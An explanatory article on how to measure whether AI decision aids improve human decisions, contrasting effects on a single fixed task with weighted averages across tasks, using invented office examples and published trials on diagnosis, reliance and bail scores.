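# Testing Whether AI Decision Aids Improve Human Decisions: One Fixed Task Versus the Average Across Tasks

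## Two questions about the same decision aid

An AI decision aid is an AI system that gives advice, a prediction or an analysis to a person who makes the final decision. A loan officer reads a model's estimate of default risk before approving or refusing a loan. A radiologist looks at the patch of a scan that the software has highlighted before writing the report. The person may follow or ignore the advice, whereas in automation the system's output is the decision. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) lists experiments on decisions as varied as recidivism prediction, cancer images, loan approval, student dropout and chess, along with invented problems such as choosing medicine for aliens.

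The question "Does this aid improve decisions?" can mean two things. A company might ask whether the aid makes its clerks better at spotting forged invoices. It might also ask whether the aid makes its staff better on average across all the kinds of decisions they would use it for. The aid could help with invoices but make decisions worse on average, or the reverse, and a study that answers one question may not answer the other.

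### Cases, tasks and scores

A task is a recurring kind of decision with a shared goal and scoring method, such as spotting forged invoices. Each invoice is a case, one instance of the task.

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) explain that a decision problem needs a state of the world that the person does not yet know, a signal that carries some information about that state, a set of actions, and a rule that scores each pairing of action and state. In their example, a traveler decides whether to book a flight. The state is whether the flight will run late, the signal combines the flight's details with a model's prediction, and booking a flight that turns out to be late carries the heaviest penalty. With invoices, the state is whether the document is a forgery, and the actions are to pay or to hold. Switching on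 the aid adds the system's verdict to the signal and changes nothing else in the problem, so a change in the average score comes from how people use the verdict.

A sensible decision can still turn out badly. Someone who packs an umbrella because rain is likely has made no mistake if the day stays dry. Hullman and colleagues argue that a study should score such a choice against the best one the available information allowed, rather than against the outcome. This matters less when comparing averages, because bad luck affects aided and unaided decisions alike and cancels out over enough cases.

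Accuracy, the share of cases that people decide correctly, is the most familiar score. It counts every error as equally bad, which is rarely true of invoices: paying a forger costs more than a needless phone call to an honest supplier. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, handle unequal errors with a loss. A false negative (here, a forgery that the clerk pays) costs 1, and a false positive (a genuine invoice that the clerk holds back) costs some other amount, c. The average loss per case is then

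loss = share of false negatives + c × share of false positives

and setting c to 1 gives back the plain error rate.

Suppose two clerks, Ana and Ben, each judge 100 invoices and get 80 right. Ana pays 15 forgeries and holds 5 genuine invoices, while Ben pays 5 forgeries and holds 15 genuine ones. If a paid forgery counts as a loss of 1 and a needless hold as 0.2, Ana's average loss per invoice is 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.16 and Ben's is 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.08. An aid that shifted clerks from Ana's pattern of errors to Ben's would halve the loss without changing accuracy. Evaluators have to choose the scoring rule before they see the results, because choosing it afterward would let them report either an improvement or no effect.

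### What the aid adds

If clerks with the aid decide 80% of insurance claims correctly, the aid's effect is the difference between that figure and the accuracy the same clerks would have reached without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines a treatment effect as the difference between an outcome under treatment and the outcome for the same unit without it. Nobody can observe both, because a clerk who has seen the system's verdict on a claim can no longer decide that claim without its influence. Studies therefore compare groups, and random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in everything except the aid. The guidelines also warn about the word "baseline", which some authors use for a control group and others for the same people's scores before they received the aid. Earlier scores are a poor substitute for a control group,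 since people may improve with practice or meet easier cases later.

"Without the aid" also needs a precise definition. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, compare a person who has the aid for every decision with the same person who never has it. They distinguish this global effect from the effect of receiving the aid for the first time and from the effect of losing it after growing used to it. A clerk who loses the aid may have learned from it, or may have stopped reading invoices closely. Either way, the clerk's unaided decisions no longer show what would have happened if the clerk had never had the aid.

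The AI's own accuracy also doesn't show how much it improves human decisions. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to work through medical scenarios. Some used one of three language models from 2024, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. A complete evaluation therefore compares the human alone, the AI alone, and the human with the AI.

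### One effect per task, and their average

Write Q_t for the average quality of decisions on task t. The fixed-task effect is the change that the aid causes on that one task:

D_t = Q_t (human with AI) − Q_t (human alone)

The average effect across tasks is the weighted mean of the fixed-task effects over a stated range of tasks:

average effect = Σ w_t × D_t, with Σ w_t = 1

The task weights w_t determine how much each task counts. (Where the score is a loss, the subtraction runs the other way, so that a positive effect is always an improvement.)

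An invented office with five tasks shows how the two quantities come apart. The figures are accuracies.

| Task | Human alone | Human with AI | Effect D_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims | 70% | 80% | +10 points |
| Contract clauses | 60% | 70% | +10 points |
| Support tickets | 75% | 80% | +5 points |
| Cost estimates | 65% | 70% | +5 points |
| Forged invoices | 80% | 65% | −15 points |

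If the five tasks are weighted equally, the average effect is (10 + 10 + 5 + 5 − 15) / 5 = +3 points, and average accuracy rises from 70% to 73%. The forged-invoice task, which the clerks used to do best, becomes the one they do worst. Both the +3 average and the −15 for forged invoices are correct, though no single task has an effect of +3.

Instead of weighting the tasks equally, an office might weight them by how often they come up. If forged-invoice checks make up 2% of its decisions and each other task 24.5%, the average effect is 0.245 × 30 − 0.02 × 15, or about +7 points, where 30 is the sum of the four gains. A finance director might weight the tasks by their stakes instead, with 40% on forged invoices and 15% on each of the others. The average is then 0.15 × 30 − 0.40 × 15 = −1.5 points, even though the clerks' decisions are the same. If the other four tasks share the remaining weight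 equally, the average turns negative once forged invoices carry more than a third of the total.

In *Robust Inference for Weighted Estimands*, Vilfort (2026) derives a general limit on how far two weighted averages of the same effects can differ. The limit is the product of how much the effects vary and how far apart the two sets of weights are. If the aid had added 3 points on every task, the average would be 3 points under any weights. When effects vary, small changes in the weights can matter. Vilfort reanalyzes Project STAR, an experiment that randomly assigned pupils in 79 Tennessee schools to classes of different sizes. When every school counts equally, the range of plausible effects on test scores runs from medium to large. Allowing for slightly different weights extends that range down to zero.

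Researchers who run a medical trial in several hospitals must also choose between counting every patient equally and counting every hospital equally. *Robust Covariate Adjustment in Multi-Center Randomized Trials* (2025) discusses a trial of sedation for children in which 31 centers enrolled between 12 and 272 patients each. The average benefit was larger when every patient counted equally than when every center did, apparently because children in the larger centers benefited more. The right average depends on what the conclusion is about. An office that wants to know how many more decisions will be correct should count every decision equally, while one that is about to try the aid on a new kind of work, and wants to know how it does on a typical task, has more reason to count every task equally.

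### How fixed is a fixed task?

A fixed-task effect is itself an average, taken within one task instead of across tasks. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 68 students to diagnose three written cases with either ordinary resources alone or those resources plus ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 model. Students with the model named the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others, a gain of about 45 percentage points on the task of diagnosing a rheumatology patient.

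One of the three cases was a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis. ChatGPT usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis instead, and the students who consulted it went from 73.5% correct beforehand to 52.9% afterward. The control group scored 55.9% on the same case. The harm is about 21 points compared with the students' own first answers, but 3 points compared with the control group. Chance may well account for this discrepancy, because each group had 34 students and both worked under the same conditions until one of them opened ChatGPT. The trial shows three fixed-task effects, at least one of them apparently negative, if each disease counts as a task, but one large gain if rheumatology counts as a single task. That single figure gives the three diseases equal weight, although no real clinic sees them equally often.

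Cases make up a task, and tasks make up a range. The five office tasks may be part of all clerical work, which is part of everything people might use the aid for. A study's task population is the full range of tasks that the study is meant to support a conclusion about, including any it didn't test. If the office cares only about its five tasks, they are the whole population, and +3 is their average. If they represent two hundred kinds of clerical decision, +3 is an estimate from a sample of five, and its reliability depends a good deal on how the five were chosen.

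The data don't determine which of these readings is correct. *Estimating treatment-effect heterogeneity across sites* (2024), a statistical paper about experiments run at many sites, treated the observed sites as a fixed set in its first three versions and as draws from a larger population in a later one. The estimators stayed the same, but the interpretation of their uncertainty changed. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021), which deals with experiments in schools, lists four averages that a single trial might estimate: the average per pupil or per school, for either the schools in the trial or the population they came from. Anyone who tests a decision aid on several tasks can choose among the same four averages, with tasks in place of schools and decisions in place of pupils.

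### Better than the person, or better than both

The effect D_t compares people using the AI with people working alone. A stricter test compares people using the AI with either people alone or the AI alone, whichever scores higher. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, call a gain in the first comparison "augmentation" and a gain in the second "synergy". Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, use "complementarity" when people using the AI do better than both people alone and the AI alone, "impairment" when the aid makes people's decisions worse (as it does with the forged invoices), and "automation" when the AI should decide without them.

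The same data can show that an aid improves people's decisions and that people using it still do worse than the AI alone. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave 97 clinicians difficult kidney cases, about half of them with suggestions from GPT-5. The right diagnosis was among the clinicians' top three in 37.2% of answers without the AI and 57.5% with it, a gain of about 20 points. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%, about 20 points higher than the aided clinicians. In the rheumatology trial, however, students with the model did better (77.5%) than the model alone (71.6%).

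Whether to compare a human-AI team with the human alone or with the better of the two depends on which options are available. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, accept the human alone as the standard where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. In other cases, they point out that people who praise human-AI teams usually assume the team beats either member, since otherwise one would just use the better of the two. Most research cannot test that assumption. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes in *AutoAnalysis* come with a measurement of the AI alone.

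Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a risk formula's bail recommendation at randomly chosen hearings. The judge had the final say, and the formula was a much simpler tool than a language model. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often when it was shown, but the rate of wrong decisions did not change. The formula alone tended to do worse than the judge, largely because it recommended cash bail for people who would have stayed out of trouble without it.

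The stricter comparison also raises a problem of order once there is more than one task. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an older experiment that put several tasks through the same design, with these accuracies on two of them:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI | Against human alone | Against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
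| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |

The average gain over the better solo decider on each task is (−4 + 9) / 2 = +2.5 points. Averaging first gives 68% for human alone, 73% for AI alone and 79.5% for human with AI, a gain of 6.5 points over AI alone. The smaller figure is the fair one for an organization that could give the hotel reviews to the AI and the birds to people. Published definitions differ on which comparison to use. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity relative to one task and one dataset, whereas *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) cites a definition that picks the better of the two only after averaging.

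Averaging across people can mislead in the same way as averaging across tasks, as *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) explains. Suppose two stock planners score 50 and 90 on their own, and an AI scores 70. The weaker planner copies the AI and gets 70, while the stronger one ignores it and gets 90. Their average with the AI is 80, which is higher than the planners' average alone and the AI's score alone, both 70. Yet neither planner has beaten the higher of their own score and the AI's. The study's experiment had 69 participants, and its "human alone" condition already included a conventional ordering algorithm. The study estimates that at least 30% of people in one of its three games, and at least 60% in another, did better with the AI than both they and the AI did alone.

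## Why an aid can help on one task and harm on another

In the invented office, the aid raises the clerks' accuracy by 10 points on insurance claims and lowers it by 15 points on forged invoices. This can happen even if the clerks treat its advice the same way on both tasks, because the tasks can differ in how often the advice is right when the clerks are wrong and how often it is wrong when the clerks are right.

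### Gains and losses

Suppose a clerk has a decision in mind about an invoice and then sees the AI's verdict. If the verdict agrees, nothing changes. If it disagrees, and the only options are to pay or to hold, then one of the two must be wrong. Following the advice corrects an error when the clerk was wrong and the AI is right, and creates one when the clerk was right and the AI is wrong. The effect on accuracy is therefore

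effect = g × P(person wrong, AI right) − l × P(person right, AI wrong)

where g is the rate at which people follow advice that would correct them, and l is the rate at which they follow advice that would mislead them.

The clerks judge 80% of invoices correctly on their own. Suppose the AI judges 50% correctly and its errors are independent of theirs, so it is equally accurate on the invoices they get right and the ones they get wrong. The AI is right and the clerk wrong on 0.20 × 0.50 = 10% of invoices, and the clerk is right and the AI wrong on 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%. If the clerks follow the AI in half of all disagreements, whoever is right, their accuracy changes by 0.5 × 0.10 − 0.5 × 0.40 = −0.15, or −15 percentage points.

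On insurance claims the clerks get 70% right, and suppose the AI gets 90%. Now the AI can correct them on 0.30 × 0.90 = 27% of claims and mislead them on only 0.70 × 0.10 = 7%. Following it half the time gives 0.5 × 0.27 − 0.5 × 0.07 = +0.10. Other ways of using the advice give other effects, in points:

| How the clerks use the advice | Forged invoices | Insurance claims |
|---|---|---|
| Follow half of it (g = l = 0.5) | −15 | +10 |
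| Follow all of it (g = l = 1) | −30 | +20 |
| Mostly follow the right advice (g = 0.8, l = 0.1) | +4 | +21 |
| Follow only the right advice (g = 1, l = 0) | +10 | +27 |

When g and l are equal, the effect is that shared rate times the gap between the AI's accuracy and the person's. If the AI gets 80% of contract clauses, 85% of support tickets and 75% of cost estimates right, then following half of its advice produces all five effects in the office.

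The aid helps when g divided by l is larger than P(person right, AI wrong) divided by P(person wrong, AI right). For invoices that threshold is 4, so the clerks gain only if they follow right advice more than four times as readily as wrong advice. For claims it is about 0.26, so they would gain even if they followed wrong advice three times as readily as right advice. The threshold depends on the person as well as the AI. If the AI is right 70% of the time, following half of its advice raises accuracy by 5 points for a novice who is right 60% of the time and lowers it by 5 points for an expert who is right 80% of the time.

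The formula leaves some things out. When there are more than two options, the person and the AI can be wrong in different ways, and the advice may prompt a third answer that neither had in mind. The formula also treats the accuracy of the person's own judgment as fixed, but a clerk who reads invoices less closely because the AI will check them too becomes less accurate before any disagreement with the AI arises.

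### Telling right advice from wrong

The clerks can gain 4 points on invoices only if they can tell when the AI is right. They can't tell from its verdict alone, because an AI that is right about half of the forged invoices and half of the genuine ones is no better than a coin toss. They would need something more, such as a reason they can check (the supplier's bank account has changed since last month) or a confidence score that tends to be higher when the AI is right.

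*Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) models how a person could use an AI's confidence score. The person knows how likely their own answer is to be right, and follows the AI only when its confidence score indicates that its answer is more likely to be right. The model measures how informative the score is by how often a randomly chosen right answer from the AI has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 50% of the time for a useless score.

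Consider a person who is right 80% of the time. By Li and Steyvers's formula, an AI that is right 50% of the time and scores 90% on this measure should lead the person to follow right advice 56% of the time and wrong advice 5% of the time, for a gain of 3.7 points. A more accurate AI that is right 70% of the time but scores 60% would add only 0.2 points, because the person can rarely tell when to trust it. Li and Steyvers tested this on 110 people who had to name the most common color in a cloud of moving dots. People decided better when the AI's confidence was more informative, and in some cases a less accurate AI helped them more than a more accurate one.

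The aid's effect also depends on whether the AI makes the same mistakes as the person, but only if people can tell right advice from wrong to some degree. With g = 0.8 and l = 0.1, the invoice effect is +4 points when errors are independent. If the AI were wrong about every invoice that the clerks get wrong, it could never correct them, and the effect would be −3. If it were right about all of those invoices, the effect would be +11. The AI is 50% accurate in all three cases, and clerks who follow half of all advice blindly lose 15 points in each.

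### Why free information should never hurt

According to a standard result in decision theory, free information cannot lower the expected quality of people's decisions on any task if they understand it and use it correctly, because they can always act as they would have without it.

In 1951 the statistician Blackwell defined one source of information, A, as more informative than another, B, if A makes possible every result that B does, whatever actions are available. An invoice with the AI's verdict attached is at least as informative as the invoice alone, since the clerk could cover the verdict up. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, proved that several ways of making this comparison agree. When there are only two states, such as forged and genuine, the comparison depends only on the rates of the two kinds of error.

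The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a rational person should always look at free evidence before choosing. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, reconstructs the proof and traces the idea to an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

A small example contains the whole argument. A clerk believes that 10% of a pile of invoices are forged but cannot tell which. As before, paying a forgery costs 1 and needlessly holding a genuine invoice costs 0.2. An aid now flags 70% of the forgeries and 20% of the genuine invoices. Each group adds the following to the average loss per invoice in the pile:

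| Group | Share of the pile | Loss if the clerk pays | Loss if the clerk holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 25% | 0.070 | 0.036 |
| Not flagged | 75% | 0.030 | 0.144 |
| Whole pile | 100% | 0.100 | 0.180 |

Without the aid, the clerk has to treat the whole pile alike and does best to pay, at a loss of 0.100. With it, the clerk can hold the flagged invoices and pay the rest, at a loss of 0.036 + 0.030 = 0.066. Picking the smaller loss in each row can never add up to more than the smaller column total. Had the aid flagged forged and genuine invoices at the same rate, paying would have been the better choice in both rows and the loss would have stayed at 0.100. In general, if V(a, s) is what action a adds to the expected score when signal s appears, then

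Σ_s max_a V(a, s) ≥ max_a Σ_s V(a, s)

The left side is the expected score of someone who sees the signal before choosing, and the right side is the expected score of someone who chooses without it.

Since the proof is valid, an aid that lowers average quality must break at least one of its premises:

- The advice is free, in attention and time as well as money.
- Seeing the advice changes what the person believes and nothing else that affects the outcome.
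- The person knows exactly what advice they have received.
- The person updates their beliefs by the rules of probability.
- The person then chooses the action with the best expected score, using the evaluator's scoring rule.
- The person's beliefs about how reliable the advice is are accurate.

Good's theorem doesn't require accurate beliefs, because it is about what a person should expect. Ahmed and Salow point out in *Don't Look Now* that looking is better by the person's own prior beliefs, but a tip can still mislead. An evaluator measures what happens over many real cases, so for the evaluator the person's beliefs must also be accurate.

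Ahmed and Salow also challenge the premise that people know what they have observed. Suppose someone glances at an unmarked clock with one hand, which can point to any of 60 positions, numbered 0 to 59. The person can judge the hand's position only to within one step. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of these are even, so "even" looks likely when the truth is odd. At every position, the glance favors the wrong answer in this way. If a bet on odd or even costs 60 cents and pays a dollar, the person would rightly refuse it before looking, but would buy a losing bet after looking. Philosophers disagree about whether this correctly describes what the person has learned. A printed verdict of "forged" is hard to misread, so most harmful aids probably do harm because one of the other premises fails.

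### How much the advice is worth

Amin and colleagues split the effect of an aid into two parts. The first is the most an ideal user could gain by adding the AI's information to what they already know, and the second is a penalty for using that information badly. For squared error and a family of related scores, they prove that the effect equals the gain minus the penalty.

The same subtraction works for accuracy in the office. When a clerk and the AI disagree about an invoice, the clerk is right four times out of five. A clerk who knew this and had no other information would ignore the AI, so the advice is worth 0 and the whole 15-point loss is penalty. When they disagree about a claim, the AI is right in 27 cases out of 34. Always following it would gain 20 points, so clerks who follow it half the time gain 10 and have a penalty of 10. Clerks misuse the advice on both tasks, but the advice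 on claims is good enough to improve their accuracy anyway.

The value of the AI's information also depends on what the person already knows. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one patient in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy patients. If only one result is available and it is positive, the chance of disease is about 6.5%, perhaps too low to justify treatment. If both are positive and their errors are independent, the chance is about 83%, so two results can settle a decision that neither would change alone. But an AI that reads the same X-ray in the same way as an expert may add almost nothing, even if it is highly accurate.

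*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimates this value from data. The method fits one model that predicts the truth from people's decisions alone and another that also uses the AI's output, then compares the scores an ideal decision-maker could reach with each. The paper applies it to an earlier experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available useful information, and people's own judgments about 15%. After people saw the AI's predictions, their decisions contained about 30%, which means they still left out much of the information the AI offered.

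An aid's value also depends on the scoring rule. With the costs in the example above, a clerk should hold any invoice that has more than a one-in-six chance of being forged. If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is one half. One aid may be more useful at the low threshold and another at the high one. Guo and colleagues draw on a theorem that breaks every yes-or-no decision problem into simple ones, each with a single threshold. If one aid's information is worth at least as much as another's at every threshold, it is worth at least as much under every scoring rule. An office could then prefer that aid without first agreeing on what each error costs.

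People do not always benefit more from an AI that gives them more new information. In an experiment by Guo and colleagues, 421 people estimated house prices alone and then revised their estimates after seeing an AI's prediction. The researchers built two AIs of nearly equal accuracy, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. One used two features of the houses that the researchers had disguised so that people could not interpret them, and its predictions contained about twice as much information that people lacked. Yet this AI cut people's errors by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the other. When the display highlighted where the AI was adding new information, the reductions were 6.9 and 5.3 points. In older data on four judgment tasks, people gained most on the task where the AI's information was worth most, but they gained less on a census task than on one about cities, even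 though the AI's information was worth more on the census task.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People can misuse advice by treating it as independent confirmation when it is based on evidence they have already considered. For example, a clerk may notice that an invoice has an unusual total, and the AI may flag the invoice for the same reason. If the clerk counts these as two separate reasons for suspicion, he or she becomes too sure. This violates the premise that people update their beliefs correctly, even if the clerk knows exactly how accurate the AI is.

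Amin and colleagues describe the overlap with a number, λ, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. They then work out what happens to someone who ignores the overlap completely. If λ is below one half, the aid always improves this person's decisions, however weak the AI. If λ is above one half, the aid helps only when the AI's precision (the inverse of the variance of its errors) exceeds

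(τ₀ + τ_H) × (2λ − 1)

where τ_H is the precision of the person's own information and τ₀ is the precision of what anyone would believe before seeing any evidence. If both equal 1 and two thirds of the AI's evidence is old news to the person, the AI does harm until it is two thirds as precise as the person. A person who allowed for the overlap would never be harmed.

Amin and colleagues also argue that overlap depends mainly on the task. As an AI improves by drawing more evidence from the same pool of sources, the share of its evidence that the person already knows stays roughly constant. That share changes when the AI gains access to a new kind of source or when people start looking at different things. If this is right, the same aid could harm people on a task where it reads the same documents they do and help them on one where it has records they never see. However, the model is purely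 theoretical, and nobody has yet measured λ for a range of real tasks as Amin and colleagues recommend.

### Relying on advice at the wrong rate

Experiments on reliance suggest that people adjust to the quality of an aid, but not by enough. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 people did a signal-detection task, judging whether a signal was present, with and without a diagnostic aid. The difficulty of the task and the reliability of the aid varied between participants. In every condition, people did worse than they would have with an ideal strategy for using the aid, and the gap was largest when the aid was most reliable or the task was hardest. In terms of the formula, g was too low where there was most to gain. The data were collected in 2023 with a simple diagnostic aid, so they show how people weigh advice in general rather than how they respond to a modern chatbot.

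*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured reliance by how much people bid to use an AI tool. The 577 participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, where each success would earn them 50 cents. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively, a drop of 6 cents. A person who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate just observed, and who cared only about the money, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents, a drop of 20 cents. The comparison is rough, because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their ability to do so.

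The researchers also varied which diagrams the tool got wrong. They expected failures on simple diagrams to discourage people from using the tool more than failures on complicated ones, but the average bids were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment measured whether people wanted to use the tool, so it cannot separate g from l. If seeing errors makes people follow all advice less often, the consequences depend on the task. Clerks who cut both rates from 0.5 to 0.25 would halve their loss on invoices to 7.5 points and their gain on claims to 5 points.

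Wrong advice can make people much less accurate when they have little other information. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers deliberately chose a weak model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got almost all of these questions wrong. When no money was at stake, people without the AI answered 27.5% of questions correctly, compared with 9.2% for people with access to it.

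If the advice is always wrong, it cannot correct anyone, and the effect is just −l times the share of questions that people would have got right alone. The fall from 27.5% to 9.2% implies that l was about two thirds. In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. The same calculation gives an l between 61% and 74% without these incentives and between 41% and 48% with them. Participants who could choose whether to see the advice also asked for it less often when money was at stake. People can evidently resist bad advice better when they have a reason to, though they still followed much of it.

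Accuracy understates the harm here, because the AI also made people less likely to admit that they didn't know. In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without the AI and 6% with it. In the experiment that reminded them of the payments before every question, the shares were 41% and 8%. Based on that experiment's averages, people lost about 3 cents over the six questions without the AI and about 36 cents with it. Accuracy fell from 27% to 16%, but much of the extra loss came from wrong answers replacing "I don't know". An office where clerks can send doubtful invoices to a specialist would miss this kind of harm if it counted only correct decisions.

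Marcoccia and colleagues chose their questions to make the AI fail, and stronger models from 2026 often answered all but the hardest one correctly. The experiments therefore estimate l under unfavorable conditions and do not estimate g. People might be just as ready to follow an aid that is usually right, and such an aid could improve their accuracy.

Even people who know what information an AI lacks can rely too much on its advice. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) asked 752 people to screen résumés with advice from a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the first 20 rounds, the participants and the AI saw ratings of each candidate's education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which counted most in the formula for the right answer. The researchers told them the AI did not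 have this rating. Participants made an initial decision, saw the advice, then made a final decision. Some saw only the recommendation, and others also saw a short or long version of the AI's reasoning.

When participants had the extra rating, their final decisions matched the AI's recommendation 77.3% of the time without the reasoning, 81.3% with the short version and 81.7% with the long one. The extra rating raised accuracy by 18.2 points for participants who saw no reasoning, 16.2 with the short version and 15.0 with the long one. Chen and colleagues conclude that showing the reasoning led people to make less use of what only they knew.

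Part of that difference may come from where people started. The 18.2, 16.2 and 15.0 points are improvements over the first 20 rounds, and Chen and colleagues report that the reasoning made people slightly more accurate in those rounds, when the AI had all the information they had. Higher accuracy at the start makes the improvement smaller even if people use the extra rating equally well. Still, agreement with the AI rose in both halves of the experiment. The extra trust was useful when the AI had the same information as the participants, but riskier once they had important information that the AI lacked.

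## Testing an aid on one fixed task

A test on one task estimates a single difference, such as the 10 points that the aid adds to the clerks' accuracy on insurance claims. The setup of the test determines which clerks, claims and version of the aid that figure applies to.

### Setting up the test

"Insurance claims" is too vague a description of a task to test an aid on. Evaluators need to specify who decides (say, clerks with at least six months in the job), which actions they can choose, how long they have for each claim, and what they would consult without the aid. An aid that helps hurried trainees may not help senior clerks who have more time.

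Ideally, the claims are a random sample of those the clerks will face, but researchers sometimes have good reasons to choose differently. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) tested an aid that estimates whether the person in a photograph is over 21. After two pilot studies, they picked 160 photographs to spread people's answers evenly, half of people aged 16 to 19 and half of people aged 23 to 26. This left room for both the participants and the AI to contribute. Someone checking ages at a bar also meets customers who are obviously well over 21, and the aid would not improve those judgments. The experiment therefore estimates the aid's effect on judgments about people close to the age limit, which is probably larger than its average effect across a bar's customers.

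The aid must also stay the same throughout the test. If the supplier replaces the model halfway through, the result averages over two aids and may not be accurate for either. Evaluators can prevent this by generating all the advice in advance and storing it with the instructions and settings that produced it.

Scoring requires a right answer that doesn't depend on the AI or on the people taking the test. A person's recorded age comes close to meeting this requirement. In some fields, the best available answer is expert opinion. Caplin and colleagues adapted their design from a radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues (2023), which combined several experts' assessments to define the right answer. If such experts tend to make the same mistake as the AI, a participant who follows the AI in making that mistake is scored as correct.

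### Randomizing over people or over cases

Evaluators can randomize the aid over clerks, giving it to some and not others, or over claims, giving it to every clerk on some claims and not others. Randomizing over claims is usually far more precise. Suppose 40 clerks each judge 100 different claims. They average 70% accuracy without the aid and 80% with it, and individual clerks' accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points around those averages. If 20 random clerks get the aid, one group may happen to have better clerks, and the standard error of the estimated effect (the typical size of its chance error) is about 3.4 points. If every clerk instead has the aid on a random half of the claims, each clerk's accuracy with the aid is compared with the same clerk's accuracy without it. The standard error then falls to about 1.3 points, provided that the aid helps all clerks equally. Randomizing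 over clerks would take about 270 clerks to match that precision.

This precision comes with a risk of spillover, which occurs when the aid affects decisions that people make without it. If clerks learned from the AI and their unaided accuracy rose from 70% to 74%, the study would report a gain of 6 points instead of 10. If they read less closely and their unaided accuracy fell to 66%, the study would report a gain of 14 points. Randomizing over people avoids both errors because the comparison group never sees the aid.

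Even then, people may talk to each other, or several of them may share a case. Cluster randomization assigns whole groups, such as hospital wards, to have the aid or not. A nurse who had risk scores for only some patients on a ward might divide attention differently among all of them. Columbia University's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes a cluster-randomized trial of CONCERN, a system that turns patterns in nurses' monitoring of patients into hourly risk scores for the care team. AMIA, a US association for medical informatics, reports that the trial covered two health systems and found a 35.6% lower risk of death with the scores. The trial measured patient outcomes, which depend on everything staff did after a warning, so it doesn't show which decisions improved. Cluster trials also need many groups, because adding patients to the same few wards does little to even out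 differences between wards.

The feedback people get during a study also affects the result. Participants in the age experiment never found out whether their answers were right. According to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), seeing the correct answer after each case can help people judge their own accuracy and the AI's, and learn how to combine the two. A study without feedback may therefore understate how much an aid will help people who regularly learn how their decisions turned out. A study with instant feedback may overstate how much it will help clerks who wait months to hear that a claim was fraudulent, or never hear. The feedback in the study should resemble the feedback on the job.

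### A risk score for bail decisions

The trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomized over cases. At a first hearing, the judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risks of missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A further formula turns these scores into a recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed 1,891 first arrests, and the judge saw the scores and recommendation at a randomly chosen half of the hearings. The researchers computed the recommendation for the other half as well, so they could compare it with the judge's decision at every hearing:

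| Judge's decision | Formula's recommendation | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Release | Cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail | Release | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

The table shows where the 5.6-point rise in agreement mentioned earlier comes from. The judge required cash bail at 25.2% of hearings without the score and 25.6% with it, so the score seems to have changed who had to pay bail more than how many people did.

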